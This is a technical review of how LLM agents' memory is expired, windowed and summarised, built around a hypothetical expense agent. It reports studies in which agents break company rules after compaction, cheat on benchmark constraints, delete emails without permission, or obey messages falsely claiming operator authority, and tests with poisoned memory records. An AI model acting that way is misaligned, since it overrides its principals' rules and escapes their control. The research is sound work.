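share of stored records that are stale = 1 − (T/L) × (1 − e^(−L/T))

If a fact changes every 90 days on average and the TTL is 30 days, about 15% of stored records are stale (1 − 3 × (1 − 0.717)). But 72% of the records that the harness deletes are still true. The table compares this case with facts that change faster or slower, and with a longer TTL.

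| Average time between changes | Stale, 30-day TTL | Deleted while true, 30-day TTL | Stale, 180-day TTL | Deleted while true, 180-day TTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 68% | 5% | 94% | 0% |
| 90 days | 15% | 72% | 57% | 14% |
| 900 days | 2% | 97% | 9% | 82% |

Both shares depend only on the ratio of the lifetime, L, to the average time between changes, T, so changing the lifetime to improve one share worsens the other. To keep the stale share at 15%, L has to be a third of T, which is about three days for the facts in the table that change fastest and 300 days for those that change slowest.

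An expense agent's store could easily contain all three kinds. A note about which manager is covering for a colleague may be wrong within days, while the rule on receipts may stay the same for years. If half the agent's new records covered the fastest-changing facts and half the slowest, a 30-day TTL would leave 35% of the store stale. Nearly all the stale records would be about fast-changing facts, and nearly all the true records the TTL deleted would be about slow-changing ones.

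Real changes sometimes follow a schedule, which can make age an even worse guide to whether a note is still accurate. If finance revises its limits every January, a note written in December is probably wrong within weeks, while one written in late January stays accurate for most of a year.

### When facts change faster than expected

Wu and colleagues tested what happens when a developer misjudges how quickly facts change. They gave an agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B a set of true facts about a simulated world, then changed the facts without warning. In the main test world, the agent succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a fact that was still true, but on only 6.3% when the fact had changed.

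In a second world, the researchers varied the speed of change over a tenfold range. One policy rechecked each kind of fact on a schedule based on published estimates of its half-life. Like a TTL, it relied on the assumption that a record's age shows how far to trust it, but it didn't delete anything. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Slowest change | 2.5 times faster | 5 times | 7.5 times | 10 times |
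|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life schedule | 68.3 | 65.9 | 58.2 | 50.6 | 46.7 |
| Recheck whenever the budget allows | 66.0 | 65.2 | 63.5 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| ERRAND | 69.7 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| ERRAND, told the true speed | 71.7 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

The schedule was almost as good as ERRAND when facts changed slowly, but worse than every other policy at the three fastest rates of change. It kept rechecking facts that were due while others had already changed.

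ERRAND, the researchers' own policy, treats each check as a purchase. An action spent on checking a fact isn't available for the task, so the policy estimates what the check would be worth:

value of a check = min(qℓ, (1 − q)g)

Here q is the chance that the record is stale, ℓ is the loss from using it if it is stale, and g is the benefit lost by ignoring it if it is true. Suppose that following a wrong hotel limit takes ten minutes to correct, and ignoring a correct one wastes two minutes because someone has to ask a manager. A check saves only six seconds on average when q is 1% or 95%, because the agent already has good reason to use the record in the first case and ignore it in the second. It saves the most, 100 seconds, when q is one in six.

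Under the random-change formula, a fact that changes every 90 days reaches that level of doubt 16 days after the last check, and one that changes every ten days reaches it after two. ERRAND also factors in how often the agent uses a record and how long the answer is likely to remain useful. When the agent observes a fact during its work, ERRAND updates its estimates without a separate check.

### Removing a stale record doesn't supply the new fact

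In the main world, Wu and colleagues also tested an ideal filter that identified and hid every stale record. It raised overall success only from 51.1% without upkeep to 53.8%. ERRAND reached 71.9% when it could use up to 12 of every 100 steps for checks.

The filter improved the records that the agent used, and success on the steps where it relied on one rose from 48.9% to 70.9%. But on other steps the agent now had nothing to rely on. An ordinary TTL would probably have helped even less here, because it can't identify stale records as precisely as the filter and also removes true ones. A TTL could do better where the agent has a good fallback, as the expense agent does when its standing instructions are right.

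Checking has to be selective to help much. In the same world and with the same limit on checks, rechecking records on a fixed schedule raised success to 61.4%, about the same as rechecking records chosen at random (60.8%).

The experiment also gives a reason to hide expired records rather than delete them. Facts in the simulation sometimes returned to an earlier value, as the hotel limit did when finance restored it to $150. When the researchers made ERRAND assume that every change was permanent, its success rate fell by five points. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* similarly treats rechecking a memory and forgetting it as separate operations.

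These results come from one small model in simulated worlds, and ERRAND's advantage shrank with an even smaller one. More importantly for drift, the agent received its facts in a briefing, and Wu and colleagues didn't test memories it had written itself. The loop in which an agent copies its own decisions therefore couldn't start.

### The number of records is still open

A TTL doesn't cap the number of records. In *AMV-L*, Bamidele (2026) measured how this affects a running system. An automated workload wrote 50,000 records, made 10,000 searches and sent 10,000 questions to a language model, all on one laptop. Bamidele ran it with a TTL, with a policy that kept only recently used records searchable, and with AMV-L, which scores records by their use.

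| | TTL | Recently used | AMV-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records searched, 95th percentile | 4,824 | 261 | 690 |
| Median response time | 0.81 s | 0.15 s | 0.19 s |
| Requests that took over 2 seconds | 13.8% | 0.343% | 0.007% |
| High-value share of retrieved records | 42.7% | 92.3% | 92.8% |

The TTL system was slow because it had to search so many records. Longer prompts don't explain the delay, since all three policies had the same cap on how many records could enter the prompt. The TTL system's prompts also contained more low-value records, which could take the place of useful ones.

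The size of the gap is hard to generalise because Bamidele doesn't give the length of the TTL, and a shorter one would have left fewer records to search. The TTL system did better on one of his five measures of retrieval quality, a value-weighted score, but the value labels came from the artificial workload. He also didn't check whether the model's answers were correct.

AMV-L's own rule has a weakness like that of renewal by use. A record's score decays with time, rises when the record is a candidate in a search, and rises further if the record enters the prompt. But every record in the top tier is a candidate in every search, so a record's score can rise just because it is in that tier. None of these increases depends on whether the record is true or led to a good decision.

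### Lifetimes in commercial systems

Amazon's agent platform, AgentCore, separates raw events, such as the messages in a conversation, from the long-term records it extracts from them. Developers must choose a lifetime for the raw events, according to Amazon's reference page *Memory*. The long-term records have no built-in expiry, but Amazon explains how to add one in *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, republished by HKU SPACE, a college in Hong Kong.

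| System | What expires | Lifetime | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Unused facts and preferences | 28 days | Deletion |
| AWS AgentCore, raw events | Messages and other events | 1 to 365 days, set by the developer | Deletion |
| AgentCore with Amazon's suggested policy | Records of past conversations | 90 days by default | Deletion by a nightly job |
| SurrealDB | Facts from conversations | 7 days by default | Hidden from ordinary searches |

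Amazon's engineers describe a customer support agent that treated a billing dispute as active four months after it was resolved. A 90-day time-to-live (TTL) would have removed the record of the dispute by then. But the record became wrong the day the dispute ended, and an agent that had saved it shortly before could still have relied on it for almost three months.

The engineers also suggest keeping summaries for 30 to 60 days, general facts for 6 to 12 months, and procedures (what the agent has learned about how to do its work) possibly with no expiry date. Procedures may well be worth keeping the longest, but they are also the records most likely to contain a bad habit, such as "approve late taxis without a receipt". Without an expiry date, the agent might keep that habit indefinitely. The engineers recommend checking that procedures are still valid as the work changes.

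An expiry date on one record doesn't cover information that has been copied into another. AWS's *Memory types* gives the example of a customer who mentions a favourite shoe brand, which the service extracts and keeps as a long-term record. The conversation may expire after 30 days, but the agent can keep recommending that brand for years.

Merging records can have the same effect. In Amazon's suggested policy, a nightly job scores each record by its age and use, and a model combines the low-scoring ones into a new record. The TTL runs from a record's creation date, so the combined record would presumably get a fresh 90 days, even if its contents were already 80 days old. A fact could pass from one merged record to the next and never expire. A harness could prevent this by giving each merged record the date of its oldest source.

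### Does expiry make an agent's decisions steadier?

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Bamidele tested whether expiry reduces drift over repeated runs, and the documents from GitHub, Amazon and SurrealDB don't report such a test. The vendors give other reasons for limiting memory. GitHub wants to prevent stale information, and AWS warns in its design guidance that agents which never archive or delete memories will need more and more storage. Amazon's lifecycle policy is also meant to help companies comply with privacy law.

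That policy does include a simple check on behaviour. A developer asks the agent the same questions before and after the nightly job, and a judge model scores both answers from 0 to 1. The later answer passes if it scores at least a set minimum, such as 0.7, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.70 would still pass. The check can show that the job has deleted something important. It wouldn't show an agent becoming more lenient over several months, because it only compares answers from before and after a single night's job.

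A direct test for the expense agent would run several copies through the same claims, some with a 30-day TTL, others with a rolling window of 60 records, and others with no limit. It would then apply the same fixed probes to each saved memory. The claims would have to arrive unevenly, because at a steady two a day the TTL and the window hold the same records. The harness would also need a simulated clock, because if researchers replayed 100 days of claims in an afternoon and dated the records by real time, none would expire.

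The probes should cover both changed facts and borderline decisions. Deleting the $180 note ends its direct influence that day, but copies of a lenient taxi decision can remain after the original record is gone.

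## Does summarising old memories keep behaviour steady?

Windows and expiry dates remove whole records. Compaction can keep something from every record, because a model replaces the older ones with a summary.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents usually summarise old memories. When the prompt reaches about 90% to 95% of the model's limit, the harness asks the model to summarise its work so far, then starts a new prompt with that summary. The model writes its next summary from this one and whatever has happened since.

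A summary could make an agent's behaviour steadier by leaving out odd decisions that the agent might otherwise copy. But researchers have mostly measured what summaries lose, and the losses include rules that constrained the agent's behaviour.

### One rule, three rewrites

Suppose finance sends the expense agent a new rule on day 5, and the harness compacts the agent's memory every 20 claims.

| Version | Text in memory |
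|---|---|
| Original message | Approve a taxi without a receipt if the employee landed after midnight and the fare is under $50. Send other missing receipts to a manager. |
| After claim 20 | Taxis under $50 don't need a receipt after a late flight. |
| After claim 40 | Late taxis don't need a receipt. |
| After claim 60 | Finance is relaxed about taxi receipts. |

The first rewrite drops the mention of the manager and turns "after midnight" into "late". The second drops the $50 limit, and the third turns a narrow exception into a general attitude. Each version is a fairly reasonable shortening of the one before. But the model can't restore the $50 limit in the third rewrite, because the second no longer contains it. The agent might now approve a $52 taxi ride mid-afternoon.

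In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a real case of advice hardening in this way. GPT-5.4 read summaries of 768 successful attempts at simulated household tasks and wrote ten pieces of advice. The smaller GPT-5-nano then rewrote this memory 200 times, reading six of the summaries each time. An early version included advice to use the desk lamp for tasks that involved examining an object under a light. The final version had 38 items, and 21 of them were instructions to always light targets with the desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks needed one. It no longer included a useful tip that cooling and cleaning are simpler than heating.

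With the original advice, Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of the 48 tasks. After the advice had been rewritten 200 times, it completed 22, close to the 19 it completed without memory. The model rewriting the advice was weaker than the one that wrote it, so a better model might have done less damage.

### When a summary drops a rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested more directly whether compaction changes what agents do. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did unrelated work until a user asked for something the rule prohibited. A program checked whether the agent's tool call broke the rule, so the main result didn't depend on a judge model.

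Chen tested seven models from different families on nine rules, three times each, under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes (189 per condition). The table shows the four relevant conditions and leaves out the three that involved attacks on the memory.

| Condition | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule still in the full history | 0% |
| History compacted | 30% |
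| History compacted, rule protected | 0% |

After compaction, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each did so in 59% of episodes. Chen points out that DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule at all (37%), but the difference between 16 and 10 episodes out of 27 could be chance.

Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points, because models often follow those norms without being told. The expense agent's receipt rule is company-specific, so it would be at greater risk.

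The missing rule, rather than the length of the session, seems to cause the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the company-specific rules in 60% of episodes when Chen removed the rule from its summary, and in none when he put it back. It also broke none when its history was long but uncompacted.

Chen then gave models each other's summaries, running 15 episodes per combination. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% to 13% when it used GLM-5.1's summaries. A company could therefore make its agent less reliable by switching to a cheaper summariser, even if the model that approves claims stays the same.

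These summaries were deliberately short. When Chen raised the word limit from 15 to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Repeating the compaction increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

Salle and colleagues studied much longer tasks. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a piece of software, but could not copy the original, base their version on it or use the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules and the tenth left out nearly two, although the summary prompt asked the model to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

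However, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they began. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating could instead have led agents to leave out the rules, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it.

Summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of the 269 instructions users had given. They lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its files what it is building, but it can't tell from them that a user told it not to touch a certain folder.

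### Keeping rules out of the summary

Chen's remedy, Constraint Pinning, stores each rule separately and puts it back into the prompt word for word after every compaction. This prevented every violation in the main experiment and used about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history, so pinning didn't make them refuse legitimate requests.

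Pinned rules, like instructions kept outside a rolling window, need a person or program to recognise each rule, copy its wording and remove it when it changes. Pinning also failed in 17% of episodes in which a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules. Labelling the pinned rules as impossible to override reduced the failure rate to 10%.

Developers can get the same protection by putting rules in the system message, if the harness leaves that message out of compaction. Chen found that violations did not increase for rules placed there, but rose by 33 to 50 points for rules in user messages, memory entries or tool results.

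### The same records on three schedules

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the damage comes from the records or from the way a model processes them. They used the same household-task records to build a memory on three schedules:

- one pass over all the records
- a separate pass for each type of task, with the results joined together
- small batches, with the model revising the memory after each one

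Small batches gave the worst results, 17 to 38 percentage points below a single pass. Separate passes for each type of task worked better than one pass over a mixture.

The researchers saw a similar effect with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without memory. The records included the correct solutions, so bad source material couldn't explain any decline. In one run, the model solved every puzzle with a memory written in one pass, but only 53% after ten rounds of revising the memory puzzle by puzzle. When they repeated the experiment ten times, the model solved an average of 70% with the one-pass memory and 56% with the revised one, a much smaller gap.

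Some of the fall from 100% may be due to selection, since the model could have solved some of those puzzles by luck. But selection can't explain why average accuracy on a larger set of 33 puzzles fell from 55% after one round of updates to 39% after ten.

To find out which part of the update caused the damage, the researchers restricted what the model could see and change. The table shows accuracy on new puzzles after 400 updates. Without memory, the model scored 38.6%.

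| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing entries | 43.2% |
| Adds entries, can see earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes entries, can see earlier ones | 64.0% |
| Adds entries, can't see earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the solved examples unchanged | 76.6% |

The table doesn't clearly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewrites gained only 6.8 points, equal to the standard deviation between runs of the default method. Hiding earlier entries from the model gained another 20 points, so poor entries may mislead the model when it writes new ones, even if it leaves the old ones unchanged. This effect seems to depend on frequent updates, because hiding earlier entries didn't help when the model updated its memory only after every eight examples.

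Updating less often also reduced the damage. Accuracy with rewriting rose from 43% to 59% when updates came after every 32 examples instead of after every one. If the expense agent must summarise its claims, a monthly rewrite may be safer than a daily one.

Shortening records may do little harm if the model never merges them. On the household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 91% of the time when it had a separate short summary of each past attempt. It succeeded 57% to 75% of the time with three methods that distilled general lessons from the same attempts, and 52% of the time without memory.

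Stronger models also declined. When four models managed their own memories as coding agents, their accuracy on the puzzles rose and then fell. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory, peaked at 58%, and then fell to 48%, so it still benefited from memory at the end. Comparing a final score with a peak exaggerates the fall, though, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

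### Four ways for memory to degrade

AgingBench, a benchmark by Zhu, Ro and colleagues, compares summaries with other kinds of memory over longer periods. Its latest version covers six scenarios, including a research assistant and a software planner, with ten memory systems and six models. The researchers completed over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each. A program inserts facts into generated conversations and tests the agent on them later, so the correct answers are already known and scoring needs no judge model. The benchmark distinguishes four kinds of degradation.

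| Kind | What happens | Example for the expense agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Writing or rewriting loses a fact | The summary omits the $25 receipt threshold |
| Interference | Similar records get in the way of the right one | The agent applies another department's hotel limit |
| Revision | The agent uses an old version of a fact | It still applies the $180 limit after finance restores $150 |
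| Maintenance | An operation on the memory removes facts | A new summarising model drops old exceptions |

To locate a fault, the researchers ask the same question under three conditions. The agent first uses its memory as normal. They then replace its retrieval step with an ideal one, which returns every stored item containing the answer or a competing value. Finally, they give the agent the relevant passages from the original conversations. The differences in accuracy give three errors:

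retrieval error = accuracy with ideal retrieval − normal accuracy

writing error = accuracy with original passages − accuracy with ideal retrieval

use error = 1 − accuracy with original passages

In one example, a user's budget app worked with ZephyrBank, while Alex's app worked with StarlingBank. When asked which bank the user's app worked with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Ideal retrieval corrected three of them. The other three needed the original conversation because their stored memories no longer connected ZephyrBank with the user's app.

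A summary that always sits in the prompt has no retrieval step to replace, so the researchers check whether it still contains the right value. If the value is missing, they count that as a writing error.

### Verbatim and rewritten stores

The table compares four AgingBench systems after 50 sessions, all using gpt-6-luna.

| Memory | Facts no longer stored | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Outdated answers about changed facts |
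|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages, found by search | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Notebook that the model edits | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Summary rewritten every session | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Latest session in full, summary of the rest | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

Keeping the original text prevented losses but left old versions that could be confused with new ones. The system in the last row gave the fewest outdated answers, but it answered only 2% of questions about unchanged facts correctly, compared with 62% for the original passages and 87% for the notebook. Each changing fact had 24 versions in 50 sessions, so the newest was usually in a recent conversation. The user stated the unchanged facts only early on, so they had to survive dozens of rewrites. A receipt rule that finance announces once and never changes could be lost in the same way.

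The word limits were also tight, at 2% of the length of the summarised history. In one run, a user mentioned a favourite cosmetics brand in session 4. The summary still included it at session 30, but the line had moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the text. Over the next five sessions, every new summary was too long, and the harness cut 159 to 630 words from the end of each, which removed the brand. A larger limit or a different rule for cutting might have kept it.

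The edited notebook worked well only with a capable model. With gpt-4o-mini, it lost 76% of its facts, and in one run a single update deleted 86 notes and left five.

These scores measure recall. They don't show whether an agent becomes more lenient, although Chen's experiment showed that losing a rule can have that effect.

### Replacing the model that writes the memory

AgingBench also tests what happens when a company changes models. At session 30, Zhu, Ro and colleagues replaced the model that maintained the memory but kept the one that answered questions. The table shows how many percentage points this added to or took from the share of early facts still stored at session 50, compared with a run that kept both models.

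| Old model → new model | Notebook | Summary rewritten every session | Latest session plus summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini → gpt-6-luna | +21 | +3 | −7 |
| gpt-6-luna → gpt-4o-mini | −18 | −24 | +1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Haiku 5.5 | +1 | −22 | −64 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 → Haiku 4.5 | 0 | +5 | +4 |

Replacing the model changed results by at most 3 points in the search-based stores. In the rewritten memories, upgrading the model could be worse than downgrading it. When each model did all the writing in the latest-session system, Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of the facts and Haiku 5.5 lost 88%. When Haiku 5.5 took over, it rewrote its predecessor's summary and lost most of what was in it.

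For the GPT models, the standard deviation between runs was 13 to 50 points, so the smaller changes in the table may be noise. Still, a company that upgrades its summariser should keep a copy of the old memory, because switching back to the old model wouldn't recover the lost facts.

### Checking summaries against an unaltered log

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes a way to correct summaries before their errors build up. Its framework, Stability and Safety Governed Memory (SSGM), gives the agent a working memory that it can update and keeps a separate, append-only log of the original events. At regular intervals, software compares the two and corrects the working memory. For the expense agent, this would mean looking up finance's original message and restoring the midnight condition and the $50 limit.

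The paper argues that this limits drift. Suppose each rewrite adds an error of at most ε. After T rewrites without checks, the total error is at most Tε. If the software checks the summary after every N rewrites, and each check leaves an error of at most r, then

error ≤ Nε + r

If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε = 0.01, fifty unchecked rewrites could add an error of up to 0.5. Checking after every five rewrites would limit the error to 0.05 + r.

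The argument depends mostly on the assumption that each check succeeds. If the checking model misses the same condition every time, r could be large. The result also compares upper limits, so it doesn't show that unchecked summaries actually get worse at a steady rate.

The error is also hard to measure. The paper uses the distance between text embeddings, which might be very small even when a summary gets the hotel limit wrong.

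SSGM would also block any new memory that contradicts a set of protected facts. If the $150 hotel limit is protected, the software might reject finance's genuine change to $180. The paper acknowledges this problem but does not solve it.

Even a summary that matches the log can pass on a bad habit, because the agent may copy the lenient approvals described in the summary. The log also grows without limit, so SSGM restricts what the agent sees but not what the company stores.

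The paper reports no experiments and offers its main claims as hypotheses for others to test. One is that checks stop drift from growing over more than 100 turns. Zhang and colleagues didn't test periodic corrections, but their results give this hypothesis some indirect support, because memories written in one pass from the source records performed better than memories that a model kept revising.

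### Confining each rewrite to one part of memory

If the expense agent has a single page of summary, that page is in the prompt for every claim, so a rewrite triggered by hotel claims can change how the agent handles taxi claims. Inhar argues for keeping this interference low by splitting memory into modules, such as separate summaries for hotels, taxis and meals, and confining each rewrite to one module.

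Inhar presents this as a position, not an experimental finding. Zhang and colleagues' experiments support the part about writing to memory, since building the memory separately for each type of task worked better than mixing task types. But their harness put all the entries in the prompt for every task, so they didn't test whether retrieving only one part of the memory keeps other behaviour unchanged.

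Sorting the incoming records by task type isn't enough by itself. The harness would also have to stop the model from editing memory for other task types. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, each batch contained only one type of household task, but the model could still edit the whole memory. In a single update, it merged 50 entries into one meant to cover every type of task, and Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 37 to 24 out of 48.

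Some rules also apply across the whole memory. The $25 receipt threshold covers taxis, meals and hotels, so each of the three summaries would need its own copy, and a rewrite could lose or distort the rule in one summary but not the others. It is better to keep such a rule permanently in the prompt, outside the summaries.

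## How much useful context does a limit cost?

A limit on memory removes good records along with bad ones. Suppose an employee claims $90 for a suitcase that an airline damaged. The expense agent has handled three such claims, all months ago, so with a rolling window of 20 claims it decides the fourth without seeing them. This does no harm if the standing instructions settle the matter, but it may cause a wrong decision if they don't.

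### A cap of 50 records

*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) measured how much useful context an agent loses under a memory limit, using ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as putting a clean apple in the fridge. After each task, an agent running on gpt-5-mini stored a record of the task, its actions and the outcome, even after failures. For the next task, it saw the five records most similar to that task.

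Some agents kept every record and others kept at most 50. When a capped store was full, the harness removed either the oldest record or the one that scored lowest under TraceRetain, Reddy's method. The score is a weighted sum of features such as whether the attempt succeeded, how old the record is, how similar it is to other records, and how well later tasks went when the agent used it. Reddy set the weights by hand in one version and used a search program to tune them on 20 tasks in another.

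| Memory | Solved out of 100 (mean of two seeds) | Out of 200 | Out of 100, with misleading records | Out of 50 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 182 | 88 | 39 |
| Every record | 97.5 | 192 | 95 | 47 |
| Newest 50 | 96 | 190 | 94 | 48 |
| TraceRetain, fixed weights | 97.5 | 190 | 96 | 48 |
| TraceRetain, tuned weights | 96 | 192 | 97 | 49 |

Having a memory mattered much more than how the harness managed it. The agent solved 1.5 fewer tasks per 100 when it kept only the newest 50 records than when it kept them all, and the difference may be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals largely overlap, at 94–99% for the unlimited store and 92–98% for the newest 50, but the results are also consistent with a larger loss of about five percentage points. The other columns each come from a single seed, so differences of one or two tasks there mean very little. On one seed, even when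 the harness removed records at random, the agent solved 96 tasks, compared with 99 when it kept every record.

ALFWorld probably understates how much a memory limit hurts performance. The model solved most tasks without any memory, and many of the chores are similar, so the newest 50 records will often include a useful one. They are less likely to include one that helps with a rare luggage claim. On the other hand, no household fact changed during the test, so the limit could not help by removing outdated records.

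### When most records mislead

In a second test, Reddy followed each real record with three false ones that described the same task but contained a failed attempt. By the end, the unlimited store held 400 records, 300 of them false. Reddy then measured retrieval precision, the share of retrieved records that came from a successful attempt at a closely related task.

| Memory | Precision, ordinary records | Precision, 75% false records |
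|---|---|---|
| Every record | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Newest 50 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| TraceRetain, fixed weights | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| TraceRetain, tuned weights | 16.9% | 16.6% |

The false records filled most of the rolling window, leaving room for only 12 or 13 real ones. The unlimited store kept all the real records, but the false ones looked just as similar to the new task and often replaced them in the prompt.

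The effect on the agent's work was much smaller. With only 3.8% precision, the agent still solved 94 tasks. Reddy reports that only the two TraceRetain versions did significantly better than no memory, but unlimited memory came close. The tuned TraceRetain version solved ten tasks that the no-memory agent failed, and failed one that it solved (p = 0.012). For unlimited memory, the counts were nine and two (p = 0.065).

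The test also favoured TraceRetain, as Reddy acknowledges. Every false record was a failure and a near-duplicate, and the score penalises both. Precision counts only successful records, so a method that removes failures improves it almost automatically. The 20 tuning tasks came from the same stream as the test. A harness that didn't store failed attempts would have excluded every false record without scoring. But this rule wouldn't exclude a lenient approval, which looks like a success when the expense agent writes it.

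For the last column of the first table, Reddy froze each memory after 100 tasks and tested it on 50 new ones. The agent with the unlimited store had the highest precision in this test (45.2%) but solved the fewest tasks of any agent with memory, so precision is a poor substitute for measuring the agent's work. These tests measure how useful a memory is, but they provide little evidence about drift because none of them tested memories of different ages on the same questions.

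### Other estimates of the cost

*FlexA-Mem* (2026) also found that a token limit on memory did little harm on 147 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. Results with the limit differed from those with the full history by −0.7% and +4.1%, and neither difference was significant. The researchers had fixed their code and predictions before running these tasks, which makes the result more trustworthy.

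Lia and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning What Not to Forget*, used a scoring program of a few kilobytes to decide which parts of an agent's history to keep word for word. The program recovered 93% of the full history's accuracy. The remaining loss can be abrupt, because an agent that has lost its login access token can't take the next step, however good the rest of its memory is.

Keeping only the newest records is a weak way to choose what to store. *WritePolicyBench* (El Cham, 2026) tested storage rules on artificial streams of 200 API updates, some of which were important breaking changes. With 10 kB of space, a rolling window of the newest updates held a quarter of the stream and a quarter of the breaking changes, no better than a random selection. It also missed changes when many arrived in a short burst. A rule that stored only high-priority updates kept every breaking change in a third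 of the space, but it received a hint about each update's importance, which a real harness would have to infer. Storing only the differences between versions also kept every breaking change, without the hint.

More space can make a store worse. One of El Cham's rules removed the lowest-priority records, but only when the store ran out of room. With ten times as much space, it removed nothing, and the unimportant records it kept lowered its F1 score from 0.505 to 0.155. *MemGuard* reports a milder effect with a real model. Very large stores kept marginal and conflicting records, which made retrieval slightly less precise, while very small stores lost useful patterns.

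Money is rarely a good reason for a tight limit on an agent with short histories. In Mishra and Mishra's customer support tests, putting all past sessions in the prompt cost $0.00126 per task, compared with $0.00046 for no memory. For an agent that handles two claims a day, the difference is about 60 cents a year. The full history never gave the most extra successes per dollar, but the researchers concluded that reliability mattered more than cost.

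### A fresh prompt for every decision

A developer can also limit the view very strictly and choose its contents with care. *AgenticSTS* does this for an agent that plays Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which a typical run takes 67 strategic decisions by the model. The harness never adds the transcript of earlier decisions. For each decision, it builds a new prompt of about 5,000 tokens from five layers:

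- fixed instructions
- the legal actions and their format
- the relevant game rules
- summaries of earlier games
- strategic advice ("skills") that applies to the current situation

Because the layers are separate, the researchers could switch some of them on and off. The agent won 3 of 10 games with a basic prompt and 4 of 10 with a fuller one. It won 6 of 10 after they added skills, whether people wrote the skills or software filled them in from templates. It still won 6 of 10 when they also added summaries of earlier games.

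Ten games per version are too few to establish that the skills helped (p ≈ 0.37 for 3 wins versus 6). Reliably detecting a difference between win rates of 30% and 60% would take about 40 games per version. More importantly, all five versions had a bounded prompt, so comparing them can't show how much the bound itself helped or hurt.

The researchers also ran two public agents that keep adding to one transcript. Neither won any of its five games, and in the worst run the prompt grew to about 500,000 tokens. But those agents also differed in their software, reasoning settings and actions per model call, and one often attempted invalid actions. The researchers say a matched comparison with accumulating context in the same code still needs to be done.

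### Keep instructions outside the limit

Exempting rules from a memory limit is the best-supported way to reduce the loss of useful context. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed user instructions such as "show me the draft before sending anything" at the start of conversations of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the compaction methods they tested kept only 17% of the instructions. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved almost none.

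They then had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction into a separate list, which the harness added after the summary. The list preserved 90% to 95% of the instructions. On test questions with two options, agents chose the permitted one 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% after ordinary compaction. Chen's pinned rules had a similar effect.

Having a rule in the prompt still doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Wang and colleagues told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. It deleted no emails in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted some in 30 sessions afterwards. Restating the instruction after compaction only reduced this to 13 sessions. For a numerical rule such as the $150 hotel limit, ordinary code in the harness can check each approval, whatever is in the model's context.

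### Give different records different lifetimes

A developer can also set a separate lifetime for each kind of record. *Caching for the Future* (2026) describes a system with four default lifetimes: 2 hours for passing matters, 24 hours for details of a task, 10 days for procedures and 45 days for general facts. A model normally sorts the records. If it fails, the software sorts them by keyword, and a record containing "today" gets the 2-hour lifetime. A note saying "Finance raised the hotel limit today" would then expire before the next day's claims.

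Experimental support for this approach is mixed. In *Fortunate Recall*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) sorted facts about users into 11 categories. Their system ranked facts lower in search as they aged, with half-lives from 4 days for logistics such as travel arrangements to 19 days for a person's identity. On 516 questions about simulated users, it gave about as many correct answers as a simpler version without categories. It invented answers to 12.0% of questions, compared with 24.2% for the simpler version, mainly because it declined to answer more often. The simpler version also lacked other features that used the categories, so this reduction can't be attributed to the half-lives alone.

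On a second benchmark, built by other researchers, the categories added 10 to 13 correct answers out of 280. The reduction in invented answers almost disappeared when Mullick and Tüzün repeated the run. Language models did all the marking, and no human checked it.

### Remove records by usefulness, but keep a way back

History-based deletion helped two of the four agents Xiong and colleagues tested, which is some support for removing records by usefulness, at least when the agent learns how its decisions turned out. Under a tight limit, keeping records of actual attempts may also work better than keeping general lessons. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), agents with stored attempts succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks on average, compared with 49.0% for agents with stored lessons.

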